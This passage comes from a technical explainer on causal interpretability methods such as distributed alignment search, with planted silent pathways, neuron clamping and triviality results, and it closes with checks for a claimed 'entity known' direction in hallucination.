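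The remaining dispute is about directions whose effects cancel. In the three-neuron network, the two mixed directions change the output by +4 and −4, so one could say that both carry the input and that their effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but find it unlikely in GPT-2, because random weights produce the same result and strong contributions should seldom cancel almost exactly. They also acknowledge that their view treats layers and heads as the network's natural units. If an experimenter is allowed to mix neurons freely, rotating the three-neuron network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one.

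Readers can judge whether a layer causes hallucination without settling this dispute. On either view, the layer as a whole contributes little to the behaviour in the intact model, even if an experimenter can control it through one direction inside the layer.

### Hidden pathways with a known answer

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful swaps depend on a silent path, so Liu and Chen added such paths themselves to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, mostly on two tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

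Each planted unit computes

activation = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any of the test prompts, so the unit is silent until an intervention pushes the state past that value. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off and checked whether the answer reverted. If it did, the success was false.

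Distance from natural states was a poor guide to false successes overall, and it was misleading on the gender task. There, two common distance measures identified false successes with a ROC-AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, below chance, so false successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted path lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change.

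DAS tended to find the planted paths. Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task with the paths in place. For the three kinds of path that push individual later neurons outside their usual range, between 81% and 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted paths in all four models. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen. The search seems to take whichever route is easier, and the planted route was often easier than the model's own.

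They also prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples, mostly through planted paths.

In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of gender successes that depended on planted paths from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty did not fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes still depended almost entirely on the planted paths.

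These paths are artificial, and many were designed to favour the predicted answer. The experiment shows what DAS does when a convenient silent path exists, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary models contain one.

### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Record the normal range of every later feed-forward neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the patched run.
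2. Repeat the intervention while clamping those neurons, so that any value outside its normal range moves back to the nearest limit.
3. Divide the margin lost through clamping by the model's typical margin on natural prompts.

Suppose the typical margin is 4. After a swap, the predicted answer leads by 3, but with clamping it trails by 2. Clamping therefore lowers the margin by 5, and dividing by the typical margin gives a score of 5/4, or 1.25. Liu and Chen treat a score above 1 as a sign that the swap's success depends on activity outside the normal range.

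Clamping identified the false ones among successful interventions with a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted path pushed individual neurons out of range. This is close to a best case, because clamping such a path nearly switches it off.

In the harder case, a path spreads its influence over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its usual range, so only the combination is unnatural, as in the circle example earlier. The ROC-AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A second version first moves each layer's activity towards combinations seen on natural prompts. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but only 0.48 on gender in Qwen. Neither version covers a path that runs through attention or other token positions.

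The results from unmodified models are more reassuring. As noted earlier, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia scored above 1, and none did in Qwen. Even when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the strongest component in Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successful interventions scored above 1.

Restricted DAS in Qwen was the exception. With one component excluded, 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement (32%) scored above 1. Liu and Chen consider these possible false successes, because later layers may also react to the clamping itself and inflate the loss.

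They applied the same cut-off to models with planted paths to check what the low figures could rule out. The cut-off caught 80% to 94% of false successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unnatural.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the table for GPT-2, one direction in the residual stream reduced the margin more than the whole residual stream did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how this can happen and why it is common.

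Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w measure how strongly the margin responds to each coordinate. For small changes, the effects are

whole state: w·Δ

one direction d of length 1: (w·d) × (d·Δ)

If perpendicular directions together cover the whole state, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state. The effect of one part can therefore exceed the effect of the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

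For example, suppose later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates, so w = (1, 0), and the states differ by Δ = (1, 2). Copying the whole state changes the margin by 1. Copying the direction (1, 1)/√2 changes it by 1.5, and copying the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.5. The first direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it mixes the coordinate that later layers respond to with one that differs more between the states. The silent path in the three-neuron network is an extreme case, where the two effects are +4 and −4 and copying the whole state has no effect.

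DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer and so favours directions with large effects. To test whether this objective was inflating the effects, Tanyel and Ayvaz intervened on the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction learned with cross-entropy had three times that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. They found the same pattern across fourteen models.

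Inside the network, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most of the tested sites, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A re-examination of CausalGym, a published benchmark, found that the median DAS score is two to three times that of copying the whole state. A higher score on such a benchmark is therefore not by itself evidence that a method has isolated a variable more cleanly.

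The same caution applies to the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues present as a success. They have other evidence for it, including its close alignment with the direction that the name-movers' attention is most sensitive to. But its larger reduction of the margin (140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole state) does not strengthen the case.

Whole-state patching is an imperfect reference when it covers only one token position. In the movie-review example, two words differed between the inputs, and at an early layer, copying the state at either word had about half the effect of copying the whole layer. Patching a learned direction at one position might then have a larger effect than patching the whole state there, partly because the other position still carries the base input's information. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measure how much a position adds when they copy another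 region along with it.

IIA can hide the excess effect because it measures only whether the model's top answer is the predicted one. If copying the whole state produces that answer, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

### Could any network match any hypothesis?

DAS can only rotate the activation space, which limits what it can find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without this limit. They prove that, given five assumptions, some alignment makes any algorithm for a task match any network perfectly:

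- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, some state can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves a unique state, a complicated enough map can encode which inputs an experimenter has combined and convert the combination into a state that produces the algorithm's answer. The map would then contain the algorithm, and we could learn nothing about the network from a perfect IIA. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

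One experiment used an invertible neural network as the map to test how far this happens in practice. On the indirect object task, the hypothesised variable was the order of the names. The map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

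Learned maps had low IIA when the training and test sentences used different names. On another task, the map also failed to align a hypothesis in which the network copies its first input, with an IIA near 50%, and the researchers suspect that the map was too small. Linear maps scored close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed its ability to do the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

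Philosophers have long debated similar "triviality" arguments, which claim that almost any physical system could count as performing any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as an even stronger argument of this kind, since many had expected causal requirements to block such arguments. The usual response is to restrict which alignments count. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy.

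*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a hypothesised variable. More flexible maps make this more likely, and one such map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying flexible maps on demanding tasks when simple ones fail, because models may encode some variables nonlinearly.

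*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under matching interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

### Checks for a claim about hallucination

Suppose an experimenter uses DAS to find a direction for "entity known?", and swapping it makes a model invent facts about people who don't exist. The experimenter can check that result for each of the problems above.

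The experimenter should find the direction on one set of names and test it on others, with different question wordings and preferably different kinds of entity. This would catch a map that has memorised the training examples, like the one in Sutter and colleagues' experiment with new names. It would not rule out a silent path, since Makelov and colleagues' direction in GPT-2 still reduced the margin on new names and templates.

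Comparing the result with whole-state patching can help show whether a direction passed an interchange test for the wrong reason. Suppose copying the whole state from a famous name to an invented one raises the score for answering, relative to abstaining, by 2, while copying only the learned direction raises it by 5. The extra 3 should not count as evidence for the hypothesis. If copying the whole state has no effect, the direction's effect may depend on a normally inactive path or on effects that normally cancel. The experimenter should copy the states at all the name's tokens, because the earlier tokens may otherwise still mark the name as unfamiliar. Clamping later neurons is a further check, although a low score would not completely rule out an artifact.

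Two controls measure how much the search can achieve without a real variable to find. In the first, the experimenter replaces the weights of the tested layer, or of the whole network, with random ones and repeats the search. If the search does about as well, the original success is weak evidence of what the model learned. In the second, the experimenter gives each name an arbitrary label of "known" or "unknown" and trains DAS to make the model answer or abstain accordingly. Arbitrary labels can't carry over to new names, so this control has to test the training names in new questions. The real labels should score clearly higher on the same test.

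The experimenter should also fix the type of map and the number of dimensions before looking at the test results, starting with a single direction. If only a flexible nonlinear map succeeds, its success is strong evidence only if the same map fails on the random controls. It would also help to test a direction chosen without reference to the output, such as the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names, because the search cannot have inflated its effect. If swapping this direction at its natural size also makes the model answer or abstain as predicted, the result does not depend on DAS's training objective.
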